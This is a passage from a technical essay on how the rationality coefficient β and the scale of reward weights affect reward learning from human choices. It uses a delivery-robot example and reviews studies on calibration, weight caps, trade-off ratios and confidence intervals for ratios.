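| Simplex (features reversed) | β = 5.2 | β = 205 |
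| Weight on path length is −1 | β = 0.2 per metre | β = 200 per kilometre |

**Setting β** is the simplest option. Choosing β = 1 only defines the unit of reward and adds no assumption about the person, unless the researcher also claims to know the reward in some other unit, such as dollars.

**Setting the norm and estimating β** assumes that the true weights have the chosen norm in the chosen feature units. The same manager has a β of 5 with path length in metres and 200 with path length in kilometres. We can't tell from a β estimated this way whether someone chooses carefully unless we know the units of all the features.

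**Fixing one weight** requires a reference weight that is non-zero and has a known sign, but it gives β a unit that converts correctly, so 0.2 per metre becomes 200 per kilometre. The inverse of β, the temperature, is then 5 m. If two routes differ only in length, by 5 m, the manager picks the shorter one 73% of the time. A temperature in metres is much easier to judge than a β of 5 or 200, so fixing one weight seems the best choice when the features include a familiar quantity like distance or money.

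A researcher should check that the combination of β and the norm is plausible before fixing both. With β = 1, weights of length at most 1 and two range-normalised features, the largest possible gap in reward is √2, or about 1.41, so the model cannot give any option a probability above about 80%. If the manager picks the better of two very different routes 95% of the time, no weights of length at most 1 can reproduce that rate.

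### Calibrating β on a known reward

The researcher can also measure β separately, on a task with a known reward. Kaufmann and colleagues note that β is not identifiable without one. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) describes a calibration phase in which people act according to a given reward function, and the researcher picks the β that makes their behaviour most likely.

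For the robot, this might work as follows:

1. Give the manager a scorecard on which a route loses 0.02 points per metre and 0.5 points per second near a person, and ask for the route with the higher score.
2. Estimate β from the answers. If the manager picks B over A 88% of the time, the log-odds are 2 and the gap is 0.2 points, so β = 10.
3. Ask about the manager's own preferences and fit the product. Suppose it is (−0.1, −4).
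4. Divide by 10, which gives weights of −0.01 per metre and −0.4 per second.

The last step assumes that the manager's choices are equally noisy in both tasks. Following a scorecard is mostly arithmetic, but the manager may be unsure how much they mind a robot passing close to people. If β is only 5 for the manager's own preferences, the correct weights are −0.02 and −0.8, twice as large as the reported ones, though the trade-off is still 40 m per second.

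*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues that β should depend on context and be lower where cognitive biases are likely to distort people's judgement. If so, a single β might not hold for all the questions within one task, let alone across tasks.

The scales of the two rewards also have to be comparable. Suppose the scorecard deducted 2 points per metre and 50 points per second. It would rank all routes as before, so the manager would probably give the same answers. But the gap between A and B would be 20 points, so the estimate of β would be 0.1 and the manager's own weights would come out as −1 and −40. The calibrated weights are in scorecard points, so they describe the manager's own reward only if one point influences the manager's choices as much as one unit of that reward. This is more plausible if the two rewards share a currency, for example if both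 tasks involve spending the manager's own budget.

When no known reward is available, the 2022 study instead averages over possible reward functions. This gives a definite β, but only because the researcher's prior specifies the likely size of the rewards. Doubling all the rewards in the prior would halve the estimate.

The study also simulated people with systematic biases to check whether the fitted β stays the same across reward functions. Neither a stable β nor a close match to the biased behaviour was enough to ensure that the method recovered the true reward. This is a more serious problem than a wrong scale, because a bias can change the ratios between the weights as well as the length of the weight vector.

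### Games with unknown rationality

The same ambiguity arises when two people play against each other. In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) study zero-sum games in which each player responds noisily to the other's mix of actions. The payoff is linear in known features, with weights θ. Earlier methods for inferring θ assumed that the researcher knows the temperature τ. Virk and colleagues show that if (θ, τ) explains the observed play, then so does (kθ, kτ) for any positive k. The researcher therefore can't tell from the play alone whether the players are careful and the stakes low, or the players are careless and the stakes high.

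Their method sets the norm and estimates the temperature:

1. Count how often each player chooses each action.
2. Take the logarithm of each action's frequency relative to a reference action. In the model, this equals the difference in expected payoff divided by τ. If a player picks one action 7.4 times as often as the reference, for instance, it is worth 2τ more.
3. Fit these equations by least squares, which gives an estimate of θ/τ.
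4. Assume that θ has a known length C, usually 1. Then τ is C divided by the length of the estimate, and θ is τ times the estimate.

This determines θ and τ uniquely under two conditions. The equations must contain enough independent information to determine all the weights, as with comparisons. The players also must not choose uniformly at random, because the estimate of θ/τ would then be zero and have no direction to rescale.

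Virk and colleagues tested the method on random games with ten actions per player, five features, a true temperature of 2 and weights of length 1. The table gives the average distance between the estimated and true weights over 50 trials, each with 10,000 samples of play.

| Method | Error in the weights |
|---|---|
| Estimate τ, assume length 1 | 0.124 |
| Use the true τ of 2 | 0.140 |
| Assume τ = 1 | 0.503 |
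| Assume τ = 4 | 1.045 |

The large errors are almost exactly the size we would expect from the ambiguity. Assuming half the true temperature halves the length of the weights, which alone gives an error of 0.5, and assuming twice the true temperature doubles it, which gives an error of 1. The least-squares step doesn't use τ, so the directions of the weights, and therefore the trade-offs between features, are the same for all three assumed temperatures.

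Virk and colleagues correctly say that the result in the first row was achieved without prior knowledge of the temperature. But the method was given the true length of the weights, which is equally informative and which researchers rarely know. This probably also explains why it did slightly better than the method given the true temperature, since its estimates can't be wrong about the length.

They also tested the effect of assuming the wrong length, using weights of true length 5 and assumed lengths from 0.5 to 50. The error in the direction of the weights stayed low throughout, while the estimated temperature rose in proportion to the assumed length. With an assumed length of 0.5, the estimated temperature would therefore be about 0.2 instead of 2, and players would seem ten times as consistent as they are.

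## What a wrong rationality coefficient does to the weights

Many papers set β to 1 without measuring it. How much this affects a reading of the weights depends on the fitting method. If nothing limits the length of the weight vector, a wrong β scales all the weights by the same factor, and their ratios stay correct. If a norm constraint, prior or penalty limits the length, a wrong β can also change the ratios. The ratios can also be wrong if the person's β varied between answers but the model assumes a single value.

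### Unconstrained fits

Choices determine only the product βw, so a learner that assumes β̂ instead of the true β gets the weights (β/β̂)w, which have the correct ratios.

An error in β has the same effect whether β is estimated or assumed. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025), a planner first fits the product of β and the weights from people's choices between allocations, then attaches payments to some options to estimate β, and divides the product by that estimate. The paper splits the resulting error in a difference in reward into two parts. One comes from fitting the product with limited data. The other is the true difference multiplied by |β̂ − β|/β̂, a factor that is the same for every feature. If β is 10 and the planner estimates 8, this second part makes every difference in reward 25% too large.

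Multiplying all the weights by the same positive factor doesn't change which route is best. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a general version of this for sequential tasks: a learner with the wrong β still finds a reward that ranks all policies correctly. This holds even if the true β depends on the reward function, for instance because people take more care when the stakes are high. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), no error in β removes the noisy-choice model's guarantee that the learned reward is close to the true one, but even a small error in the discount factor does.

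These results assume that the learner knows the person's whole policy and can choose any reward function. The noisy-choice model can then reproduce every policy that gives each action a positive probability, whatever β is. If the weights are capped, the model can no longer reproduce every such policy.

### Fixing the scale twice

Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, study how a robot can choose several comparison questions at once. Their choice model has no β, which amounts to β = 1, and their prior allows only weights with ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1. They justify this cap by noting that w and cw give the same true preferences for any positive c. But scaling w changes the probabilities of noisy choices, so setting β to 1 already fixes the scale. The cap also limits the scale, and can conflict with the value implied by β = 1. The combination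 goes back at least to an earlier version of the work, *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018).

As with the range-normalised features in the previous section, β = 1 and the cap together limit how consistent the modelled person's choices can be. No option can have a probability above 1/(1 + exp(−‖ψ‖₂)), where ‖ψ‖₂ is the length of the feature difference. If two routes differ only by 1 s near people, the limit is 73%. If they differ only by 40 m of path length, the limit is almost 100% when length is measured in metres and 51% when it is measured in kilometres.

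Suppose the manager has a β of 10 and the usual weights of −0.02 per metre and −0.5 per second. The manager answers two questions equally often: whether to take route A or route B, and whether to take a 100 m route or a 140 m route with the same time near people. The manager picks B 88% of the time in the first and the shorter route 99.97% of the time in the second. The table shows the weights that best fit these answers if we assume β = 1 and have so many answers that chance plays no role.

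| | No cap, metres | ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, metres | ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, kilometres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on path length | −0.2 | −0.033 | −0.41 |
| Weight on time near people | −5 | −0.999 | −0.91 |
| Predicted probability of B over A | 88% | 67% | 86% |
| Predicted probability of 100 m over 140 m | 99.97% | 79% | 50.4% |
| Distance that offsets 1 s near a person | 25 m | 31 m | 2.2 km |

Without a cap on the length of the weight vector, the fit reproduces both percentages and the correct trade-off. With metres as the unit, this requires a length of 5.0, but the cap is 1.0. The capped fit therefore predicts percentages that are too close to 50%, and the trade-off rises to 31 m.

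The distortion is much larger when path length is measured in kilometres. Predicting the manager's answers about path length would take a weight of −200 per kilometre, far outside the cap. The fit can still explain the choice between A and B fairly well through time near people, so most of the weight the cap allows goes to that feature. The resulting trade-off is about 90 times too large, and collecting more answers won't correct it.

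The weights in all three columns rank route B above route A and the shorter route above the longer one, so they would all pass a test that only checked these two choices. But a robot using the weights in the last column would walk an extra 2 km to avoid one second near a person.

The next table keeps the cap and varies the researcher's assumed β. Each entry is the distance that offsets one second near a person.

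| Assumed β | Path length in metres | Path length in kilometres |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 m | 98 km |
| 1 | 31 m | 2.2 km |
| 10 (correct) | 25 m | 120 m |
| 1,000 | 25 m | 25 m |

In metres, the manager's true weights have a length of 0.50, so the correct β leaves them within the cap. In kilometres, their length is 20, which exceeds the cap, so even the correct β gives the wrong trade-off. Assuming too high a β does no harm here, because the weights can shrink to compensate. If the assumed β is too low, the cap stops the weights from growing enough, and the trade-off may be too small or too large.

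Removing the cap would solve the problem. Setting the length to exactly 1 and estimating β would also solve it, and gives 25 m in both units.

### What the batch study measured

The calculation above uses the logistic formula that Biyik and colleagues state as their model. To speed up sampling, their algorithm replaces this formula with min(1, exp(w·ψ)), where ψ is again chosen minus rejected. It also reports the average of the weights that remain plausible, rather than the best-fitting weights.

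With this replacement, any weights that agree with an answer give it a likelihood of 1, however large the gap in reward, so consistent answers no longer favour longer weight vectors. Weights of zero also give every answer a likelihood of 1. The cap on the vector's length still matters because it prevents a single answer from reducing the likelihood of any weights below exp(−‖ψ‖₂). For two routes that differ by 1 s near people, this limit is 37%, so it takes several such answers to rule out any weights.

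For each of five simulated tasks, including driving, moving a robot arm and landing a spacecraft, Biyik and colleagues drew 100 random sets of true weights. They simulated people who always chose the better option, so the true β was in effect infinite, but the method assumed noise. After up to 60 questions (90 in the landing task), they measured the cosine of the angle between the true and estimated weight vectors and how well the estimates predicted answers the method hadn't seen. They did not measure regret, the reward lost by acting on the learned weights.

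Their plots show the estimates converging towards the true weights. So a method can find roughly the right direction even when its assumed β is far too low, at least if the answers contain no mistakes and the questions are varied. But the study compared ways to choose questions and didn't vary β or remove the cap, so it can't show how much the cap reduces accuracy.

Ten people also answered 150 questions each in two of the tasks. Their answers may have contained real noise, but nobody knew their true weights, so Biyik and colleagues could judge the result only by whether the learned behaviour looked sensible. They found that 70 questions were enough for driving.

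### Penalties and priors

A penalty on large weights is less strict than a cap because enough data can outweigh it. Suppose the manager answers each of the two questions ten times, in the proportions above, and the researcher subtracts 0.01 times the squared length of the weight vector from the log-likelihood.

| Assumed β | Path length in metres | Path length in kilometres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 m | 140 m |
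| 10 | 25 m | 33 m |

The penalty distorts the result more at β = 1, where the weight vector must be ten times as long to fit the same answers. With 1,000 answers per question instead of ten, the penalty would matter much less, but the cap would still give 31 m and 2.2 km at β = 1.

The same goes for a Gaussian prior centred on zero, whose width is a claim about how large the weights are likely to be.

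### A β that varies between answers

So far the manager has had a single β. Standard methods also assume a single β, which they treat as the overall noisiness of the feedback. If β varies, even an unconstrained fit can produce the wrong ratios between the weights.

Suppose the manager compares A and B carefully, with a β of 10, but finds lengths hard to judge on the map and has a β of only 2 when two routes differ in length alone. The manager then picks the shorter route 83% of the time instead of 99.97%. A model with a single β would fit these choices with a lower weight on path length, giving a trade-off of 45 m per second. If the manager were instead careful about length and careless when comparing A and B, the trade-off would be 21 m per second.

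The trade-off can be wrong even if the noise doesn't depend on the question. If half of the answers to both questions come from a β of 10 and half from a β of 2, a fit with a single β gives 29 m, because the average of two logistic curves isn't itself logistic. Mixing in the answers with a β of 2 lowers the log-odds of the 99.97% probability from 8 to 2.4, but those of the 88% probability only from 2 to 1.0.

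*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* allows for this by giving each answer its own β, based on how reliable that answer is likely to be. The likelihood of answer n then contains βₙ w·ψₙ. Without a cap or penalty, an error that multiplies every βₙ by the same number is still harmless, because the weights can rescale to compensate. But the ratios between the βₙ have to be right, and the researcher needs evidence for them from outside the model. The same applies to models with a separate β for each kind of feedback.

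Merker and colleagues use a separate coefficient for each feature, and these coefficients can also differ from question to question. With each question, the robot directs the person's attention to particular features and sets the coefficients accordingly. A single β cannot replace such a set of coefficients. If the manager's coefficient were 10 for path length and 5 for time near people, a model with one β would fit the products −0.2 and −2.5. The apparent trade-off would be 12.5 m, half the true one.

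Small errors in the choice model need not cause large errors in the weights. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) identifies conditions on human behaviour, which it calls mild, under which the error in the inferred reward parameters grows at most linearly with the error in the model. It measures the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio between the true and assumed probabilities of what people do. If the true β is 10, assuming 9 gives a divergence of 0.002 for the choice between A and B, and assuming 1 gives 0.26. The linear bound applies to the parameters themselves, so it is relevant to reading the weights as well as using them.

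### Measuring the effect in grid worlds

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues ran an early systematic test in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. They used 10 × 10 grid worlds where each tile has one of four colours and the bottom-right corner is the goal. The reward has four weights, one for stepping on each colour. All four features count steps, so converting units can't change the weights relative to one another.

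The learner considered 1,000 candidate rewards spread over the unit sphere, and the true reward also had length 1. β mattered in the experiment because fixing the lengths at 1 gave the product βw length β̂ for every candidate, so the weights couldn't shrink or grow to make up for a wrong β̂.

Fixing the length of the weight vector is stricter than capping it. In the delivery example with path length in metres, the correct β for weights of length 1 is 5.0. Assuming β = 1 gives a trade-off of 31 m per second, as it does under the cap, but assuming β = 10 gives 22 m per second and β = 100 gives 20 m per second. The trade-off approaches 20 m per second because the two routes are exactly equal there, and a manager with a very high β who still picks A 12% of the time must find them almost equally good.

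The experiment with simulated people went as follows:

1. Calibrate β̂ on four known reward functions, with five responses for each.
2. Collect five responses for an unknown reward and compute the probability of each candidate.
3. Average the candidates, weighted by these probabilities, and find the best policy for the average reward.

Ghosal and colleagues did this separately for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, where the person decides when to halt the robot. They compared the fitted β̂ with a default of 1 and with the true value. Their main measure was normalised regret, which is 0 if the learned policy earns as much as the best one and 1 if it does no better than random behaviour.

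When the simulated people were very noisy, the default did much worse than the fitted β̂, which did almost as well as the true value. When the people were more consistent than the default implied, all three gave about the same regret. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that, without a good estimate, it is better to choose a value that is too low than one that is too high.

This advice is about behaviour, and results in an appendix suggest that it doesn't carry over to the weights. Ghosal and colleagues measured the squared distance between the learned and true weights, and by that measure the default did worse than the other two even when it underestimated β. Their explanation is that rewards that differ by a constant can lead to the same behaviour despite having very different entries.

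Another likely reason is the averaging in step 3. With a low β̂, many candidates remain plausible, and the average of unit vectors that point in different directions is shorter than 1. If the average pointed in the right direction but had a length of 0.6, the squared error would be 0.16, even though the regret would be zero and the ratios between the weights would be correct. So we can't tell from the squared error how often a low β̂ distorts the ratios, and we can't tell from the regret either.

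### Why overestimates do more harm

A high β̂ makes the learner treat each answer as strong evidence, including the mistakes. If the manager's β is 1, they pick B over A only 55% of the time. Suppose the learner compares the true weights with a rival pair, −0.02 per metre and −0.3 per second, under which A is better by 0.2. Each answer multiplies the odds by exp(0.2β̂), in favour of the true weights if the manager picks B and the rival pair if they pick A.

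With five answers, there is a 41% chance that A wins the majority. If it wins three to two, the learner's odds in favour of the rival pair are:

| Assumed β | Odds for the wrong weights |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 10 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 100 | about 500 million to 1 |

At β̂ = 1, a little evidence from other questions can still reverse the conclusion, but at β̂ = 100 the learner is practically certain of weights that a nearly random answer favoured.

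Now suppose the manager has a β of 10 and picks B five times. The correct estimate, β̂ = 10, gives odds of about 22,000 to 1 for the true weights, whereas β̂ = 1 gives 2.7 to 1. The cautious learner discards most of the information in these choices but still favours the true weights, so the robot will probably choose well.

Ghosal and colleagues support this account with three propositions. One is that if a person never makes mistakes, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate for any β̂. This isn't correct as stated. If the manager picks B over A and the weights must have length 1, then for every finite β̂ above zero the likelihood is highest for weights that point in the same direction as the feature difference, +40 m and −2 s. Those weights reward long routes, unlike the manager's.

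The argument needs only the weaker claim that a mistake can count heavily against the true weights and a correct answer cannot. A correct answer to a comparison always has a probability of at least 50% under the true weights. Another of the propositions shows that when the person picks a worse option, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most exp(−β̂ × the gap in reward), which shrinks exponentially as β̂ grows. The remaining proposition is that the learner becomes more confident as β̂ increases, whether or not the answers justify it.

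### Biased and real people

Fitting β̂ can also help when people make systematic errors rather than random ones. For simulated people who undervalued the future and focused too much on intense moments, regret was 0.37 with the default, 0.11 with the fitted β̂ and 0.05 with a perfect model of the biases. The standard errors were 0.08 to 0.12, so the difference between the last two is well within the noise. Fitting β̂ did not help with simulated people who were too optimistic about what would happen.

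Another test varied the default β for people who undervalued the future. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 brought the regret closer to that of the fitted β̂, and raising it to 5 increased the regret. This fits the explanation above, since the bias makes people look noisier than someone with β = 1.

Ghosal and colleagues then recruited seven people aged 21 to 58. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, which were shown on screen. The researchers deliberately made demonstrations hard by running the game at six steps per second and having the agent keep sliding if the player didn't press a key. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see how many steps each trajectory spent on each colour. The researchers fitted β̂ on four of the rewards and tested it on the fifth, which gave 35 trials.

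| Feedback | p-value, fitted β̂ against β = 1 |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | 0.34 |
| Learner chooses between the two | 0.0001 |

Fitting β̂ improved results for demonstrations, especially when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request. It made no significant difference for comparisons, probably because people answered them almost perfectly. The 35 trials come from only seven people, so the p-values are too low if the t-test treated the trials as independent. The participants were also following a reward shown on a screen rather than their own preferences.

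### A test with more demonstrations

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether the effect depends on the amount of data. Their method learns a probability distribution over rewards from demonstrations. They chose four values of β that produce behaviour ranging from nearly random to optimal in grid worlds, and trained the method on every combination of its own β and the expert's β. They repeated this for 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations, with 30 random seeds.

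With few demonstrations, the method did best when it assumed a β below the true one. With more demonstrations, the result depended more on β itself. Overall, Bajgar and colleagues find that a slight underestimate is better than an overestimate, which is consistent with the earlier study.

They again fixed the scale in advance. In their grid worlds each state has its own reward, and the method starts from a Gaussian prior with a mean of −1 and a fixed spread. For the random grid worlds in their main experiments, they drew the true rewards from the same distribution. A researcher who studies real people has no such distribution to copy, and would find it hard to define a "slight underestimate" without first deciding how large the rewards are.

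In this test, Bajgar and colleagues compared how much probability the expert and the learner put on the best action in each state, but did not measure weights or regret. In the noisy-choice model, these probabilities depend only on the product of β and the reward, so a learner whose β is half the true value and whose rewards are twice the true size would get a perfect score. Bajgar and colleagues suggest inferring β together with the rewards in future work, but then only the prior would separate the two.

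## Comparing two weights in the same reward function

Even if the fitted weights have the correct ratios, |w₁| > |w₂| does not by itself show that feature 1 matters more than feature 2. That conclusion needs four more premises, each of which can fail.

If two weights have no common unit, the reader has to state which change in each feature they are comparing. The robot's weights are −0.5 per second near people and −0.02 per metre of path, but measuring path length in kilometres changes the second weight to −20 and reverses their order. The statement "one more second near people lowers the reward by more than one more metre of path does" is true whatever the units, because it specifies both changes.

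The robot's options also have to allow changes of that size. Suppose the robot has a third feature, the number of seconds it spends close to a moving forklift, with a weight of −5 per second. This weight has the same unit as the one on time near people and is ten times as large. But the clinic has no forklifts, so the weight never affects the robot's choices there.

Comparing two weights requires the other features to stay fixed while one changes. Suppose the designer adds trip duration, with a weight of −0.03 per second. At a constant speed of 1 m/s, an extra metre also adds a second, so each metre lowers the reward by 0.05 in total. Weights of −0.04 on path length and −0.01 on duration would lead to the same choices but reverse the ranking of the two features. In their audit of published driving rewards, Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward function that penalises both collisions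 and repair costs. If the weights were −100 per collision and −0.05 per dollar, a collision with $4,000 of damage would lower the reward by 300, three times the penalty from the collision weight alone.

Finally, the estimates have to be precise enough to rank the two weights. Suppose a fit gives −0.6 for time near children and −0.5 for time near adults, each with a standard error of 0.2. If the two errors are independent, the difference of 0.1 has a standard error of 0.28, so there is little evidence of which weight is more negative. If children and adults are usually in the same places, the errors tend to be negatively correlated. With a correlation of −0.8, the standard error of the difference rises to 0.38. A reader can't work this out from the two standard errors alone, so a report should also give the covariance.

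### Three meanings of importance

Even when all four premises hold, "matters more" can mean at least three different things:

- **Trade-off ratio:** w₂/w₁, the amount of feature 1 that offsets one unit of feature 2. For the robot this is 0.5/0.02 = 25 m per second near people.
- **Share of variation:** Cov(wᵢφᵢ, R) / Var(R), calculated over a stated set of options. It measures how much of the spread in total reward comes from feature i, and the shares of all features add up to one.
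- **Effect on behaviour:** the proportion of choices that change when the designer alters wᵢ or sets it to zero.

These measures can give completely different results. Suppose the robot makes four deliveries, each with two possible routes, and none of the routes has any forklifts.

| Delivery | Shorter route | Longer route | Choice | Choice if path length had no weight | Choice if time near people had no weight |
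|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 m, 3 s | 140 m, 1 s | longer | longer | shorter |
| 2 | 400 m, 2 s | 410 m, 0 s | longer | longer | shorter |
| 3 | 800 m, 4 s | 830 m, 1 s | longer | longer | shorter |
| 4 | 1,200 m, 3 s | 1,230 m, 2.5 s | shorter | longer | shorter |

Each measure ranks a different feature first:

| | Path length | Time near people | Time near forklifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path length that offsets one unit | 1 m | 25 m | 250 m |
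| Share of variation over the eight routes | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| Choices changed by removing the weight | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Path length has by far the largest share of variation because, as on the university campus, the customers live at different distances. But for the same delivery, the reward differs between the two routes by an average of 0.55 due to path length and 0.94 due to time near people. The share of variation is therefore more useful for explaining why some deliveries score worse than others.

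Shares are also hard to interpret when features are correlated. In the warehouse log, the standard deviation is 50 m for path length and 1 s for time near people. If the two features are uncorrelated, their shares are 80% and 20%. If longer routes tend to avoid people, with a correlation of −0.5, the shares are 100% and 0%, even though the weight on time near people is the same and still affects the robot's choices. With a stronger negative correlation, time near people has a negative share.

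The effect of a weight on behaviour depends on how the designer changes it. Setting the weight on path length to zero does not change the robot's choice for delivery 1, but the robot switches to the shorter route if the designer raises that weight by more than 25% or cuts the weight on time near people by more than 20%. A claim about a weight's effect should therefore state the change in the weight as well as the set of choices.

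A weight that affects no choices may still be necessary because, as Knox and colleagues note, leaving a feature out of a reward function amounts to being indifferent to it. If forklifts started using one of the corridors, a robot whose reward function gave no weight to time near forklifts would accept any amount of it to save a metre.

### When raw magnitudes are comparable

Readers can compare two weights directly if the features share a unit and a one-unit change is sensible for both. In a warehouse with forklifts, a designer can say that one second near a forklift is as bad as ten seconds near a person. A shared unit isn't always enough. Path length and distance from the corridor's centre line are both measured in metres, but an extra metre of path is trivial, while a metre sideways might put the robot against the wall.

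Money is a natural common unit. Knox and colleagues suggest a reward for self-driving cars that measures every outcome by its effect on the net profit of everyone involved, so the amounts can be added with every weight equal to 1. A reader who wants to know what matters then has to look at the conversion rates. Some of the conversions are easier than Knox and colleagues expected. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.6 million per statistical life, which makes it worth $11.60 to reduce someone's risk of death by one in a million.

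If the features have different units, a reader can choose a reference change in each and explain the choice. Swing weights use the change from the worst to the best value in a range. Another option is to use the changes that a particular decision would cause. If a one-way system in the warehouse would add 30 m to each route and cut the time near people by 2 s, the longer route would lower the reward by 0.6 and the shorter time near people would raise it by 1.0. Time near people matters more for this decision, but a different decision could reverse the order.

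How the designer arrived at the weights also matters. Knox and colleagues heard from researchers how they had designed the rewards in eight publications on self-driving. In all eight cases, the researchers started with a linear reward and adjusted the weights or features by trial and error until the learning algorithm drove acceptably. Weights chosen this way partly reflect what helped a particular algorithm learn, so they are weak evidence of what the designers cared about.

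### The value of travel time

Transport researchers often report a trade-off ratio instead of the weights. In a linear model of route choice, the value of travel time is the weight on time divided by the weight on cost. For example, with weights of −0.10 per minute and −0.40 per dollar, a minute is worth $0.25 and an hour $15.

Tran and colleagues say that researchers can derive values of time from such a model's estimates if they specify the options and the utility function correctly, normalise the scale and deal with endogeneity. Endogeneity arises when a feature is related to something that influences the choice but isn't in the model. If toll roads are more reliable as well as faster, a model without reliability may attribute the whole benefit to the time saved and overestimate the value of time. An error in the options can make the value of time too low. Researchers usually can't observe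 which routes a traveller considered, so if the model includes a toll road that a driver has never heard of, the driver will look like someone who refuses to pay for it.

### Indifference points

A ratio of two weights covers only two features, whereas many outcomes change several features at once. A collision, for instance, also ends the trip and any further reward for progress. Knox and colleagues therefore compared whole trajectories: a trip that succeeds, a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and a car that stays parked. The indifference point is the probability of success p at which driving is exactly as good as staying parked:

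G(parked) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash),

where G is the total reward without discounting. They convert p into a distance per collision by multiplying the length of a successful trip by p/(1 − p) + 0.5. The first term is the number of successful trips per crash, and the 0.5 accounts for the half trip before the crash.

Suppose a 10 km trip earns 10 if it succeeds and −40 if it ends in a crash, and staying parked earns 0. Then p = 0.8, so there are four successful trips per crash and the indifference point is 45 km per collision. To require 100,000 km per collision, the designer would have to lower the total for a crash from −40 to about −100,000. Multiplying all three totals by the same positive number or adding the same constant to each doesn't change the indifference point.

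The individual weights can make a reward look much stricter than it is. For example, with a reward of +1 per 100 m and −20 per collision, a car that crashes halfway through a 10 km trip earns 50 for progress and loses 20 for the collision, for a total of +30. Staying parked earns 0, so under this reward the car should set off even if it is certain to crash halfway.

Seven of the nine reward functions that Knox and colleagues could evaluate score a crash above staying parked. The other two score the crash lower, but they still favour driving over staying parked when collisions are very frequent. Even the strictest of the nine favours driving for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as the paper's estimate for drunk 16–17-year-olds.

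A low collision penalty can help an algorithm learn to drive. If the penalty is high, an algorithm that still drives badly may learn to stay still, because that earns more reward than driving, and so never improve. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a low penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. If the penalty was raised during training, a reader needs to know whether a published weight is from the start or the end.

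### Ratios with an uncertain denominator

A trade-off ratio, like weights scaled to a reference weight, is unreliable when the weight in the denominator might be zero. Suppose a fit to the manager's choices gives weights of −0.5 for time near people and −0.02 for path length. The estimated ratio is then 25 m per second.

Franz (2007) explains in *Ratios*, a guide for psychologists and neuroscientists, that a ratio has no expected value or variance if its denominator is normally distributed. In the extreme case where the numerator and denominator are independent and both centred on zero, the average of many ratios is no more informative than a single one. Averaging the ratios from repeated fits is therefore a bad way to get a stable estimate.

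A standard solution is Fieller's method. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes it as testing every possible value of the ratio and keeping those that the data don't reject. For the manager, a candidate ratio r stays in the 95% set if

|ŵ₂ − r ŵ₁| ≤ 1.96 √(s₂² − 2r s₁₂ + r² s₁²),

where ŵ₁ and ŵ₂ are the estimated weights on path length and time near people, s₁ and s₂ are their standard errors, and s₁₂ is their covariance. The more common delta method (Franz calls it the Taylor method) approximates the ratio by a linear function and always gives a finite interval centred on the estimate.

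The table compares the two methods. The weight on time near people has a standard error of 0.1 and the covariance is zero.

| Standard error of the path-length weight | Delta method | Fieller's method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 11 to 39 m | 14 to 45 m |
| 0.009 | 1 to 49 m | 11 to 214 m |
| 0.012 | −6 to 56 m | above 10 m or below −140 m |

The two methods roughly agree when the denominator is five standard errors from zero. With a standard error of 0.009, the delta method misses most of the plausible high values. In the last row, the weight on path length isn't significantly different from zero, so the manager may not mind long routes, or may even like them, and no finite upper limit is justified. The delta interval nevertheless stops at 56 m. It also includes 0 m, which would mean that the manager doesn't mind closeness to people, and the data clearly rule that out.

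Franz points out that no method can avoid the problem. Gleser and Hwang proved that any method that always gives a finite interval can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence level. *Is the Linear Threshold Good Enough?* (2026) gives a related result: if the denominator could be zero, a confidence set with correct coverage can't have a finite expected length.

Sources disagree somewhat about the bootstrap, which recalculates the ratio on many random resamples of the data. In the simulations of *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019), percentile bootstrap intervals reached their stated confidence level at smaller sample sizes than delta intervals, which could fall short even in fairly large samples. But ordinary bootstrap intervals are always finite, so the theorem applies to them too. Franz recommends Fieller's method or a special bootstrap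 that resamples the test statistic instead of the ratio. The ordinary bootstrap seems reasonable when the denominator is only moderately uncertain, but it can't fix the problem in the last row of the table.

Researchers can often avoid an infinite interval by inverting the ratio. The weight on time near people is five standard errors from zero, so it makes a good denominator. One metre of path then offsets 0.04 s near a person, with a Fieller interval from −0.007 to 0.10 s. This interval contains the same information as the last row of the table and is easier to read. The manager would accept at most about a tenth of a second near a person to save a metre, and possibly none.

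If the ratio cannot be changed, researchers should report the unbounded confidence set. Franz warns that publishing ratios only when their intervals are finite can make the true confidence level arbitrarily low. A full report would also include both weights, their standard errors and their covariance, so readers can calculate the ratio they need.

### GDPO and the scale of rewards

Developers who train a language model with several rewards choose the weights themselves, so they can measure how changing a weight affects behaviour. The rewards take the place of features here. One reward may depend on whether an answer is correct and another on whether it is short enough.

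In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, the model writes several answers to the same question. GRPO adds up each answer's rewards, subtracts the group's average total and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces that answer.

*Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding raw rewards implicitly weights each one by its standard deviation. If the developer also sets a weight wₖ, the effective weight is wₖσₖ, which is a standardised weight with σₖ computed over the group of answers.

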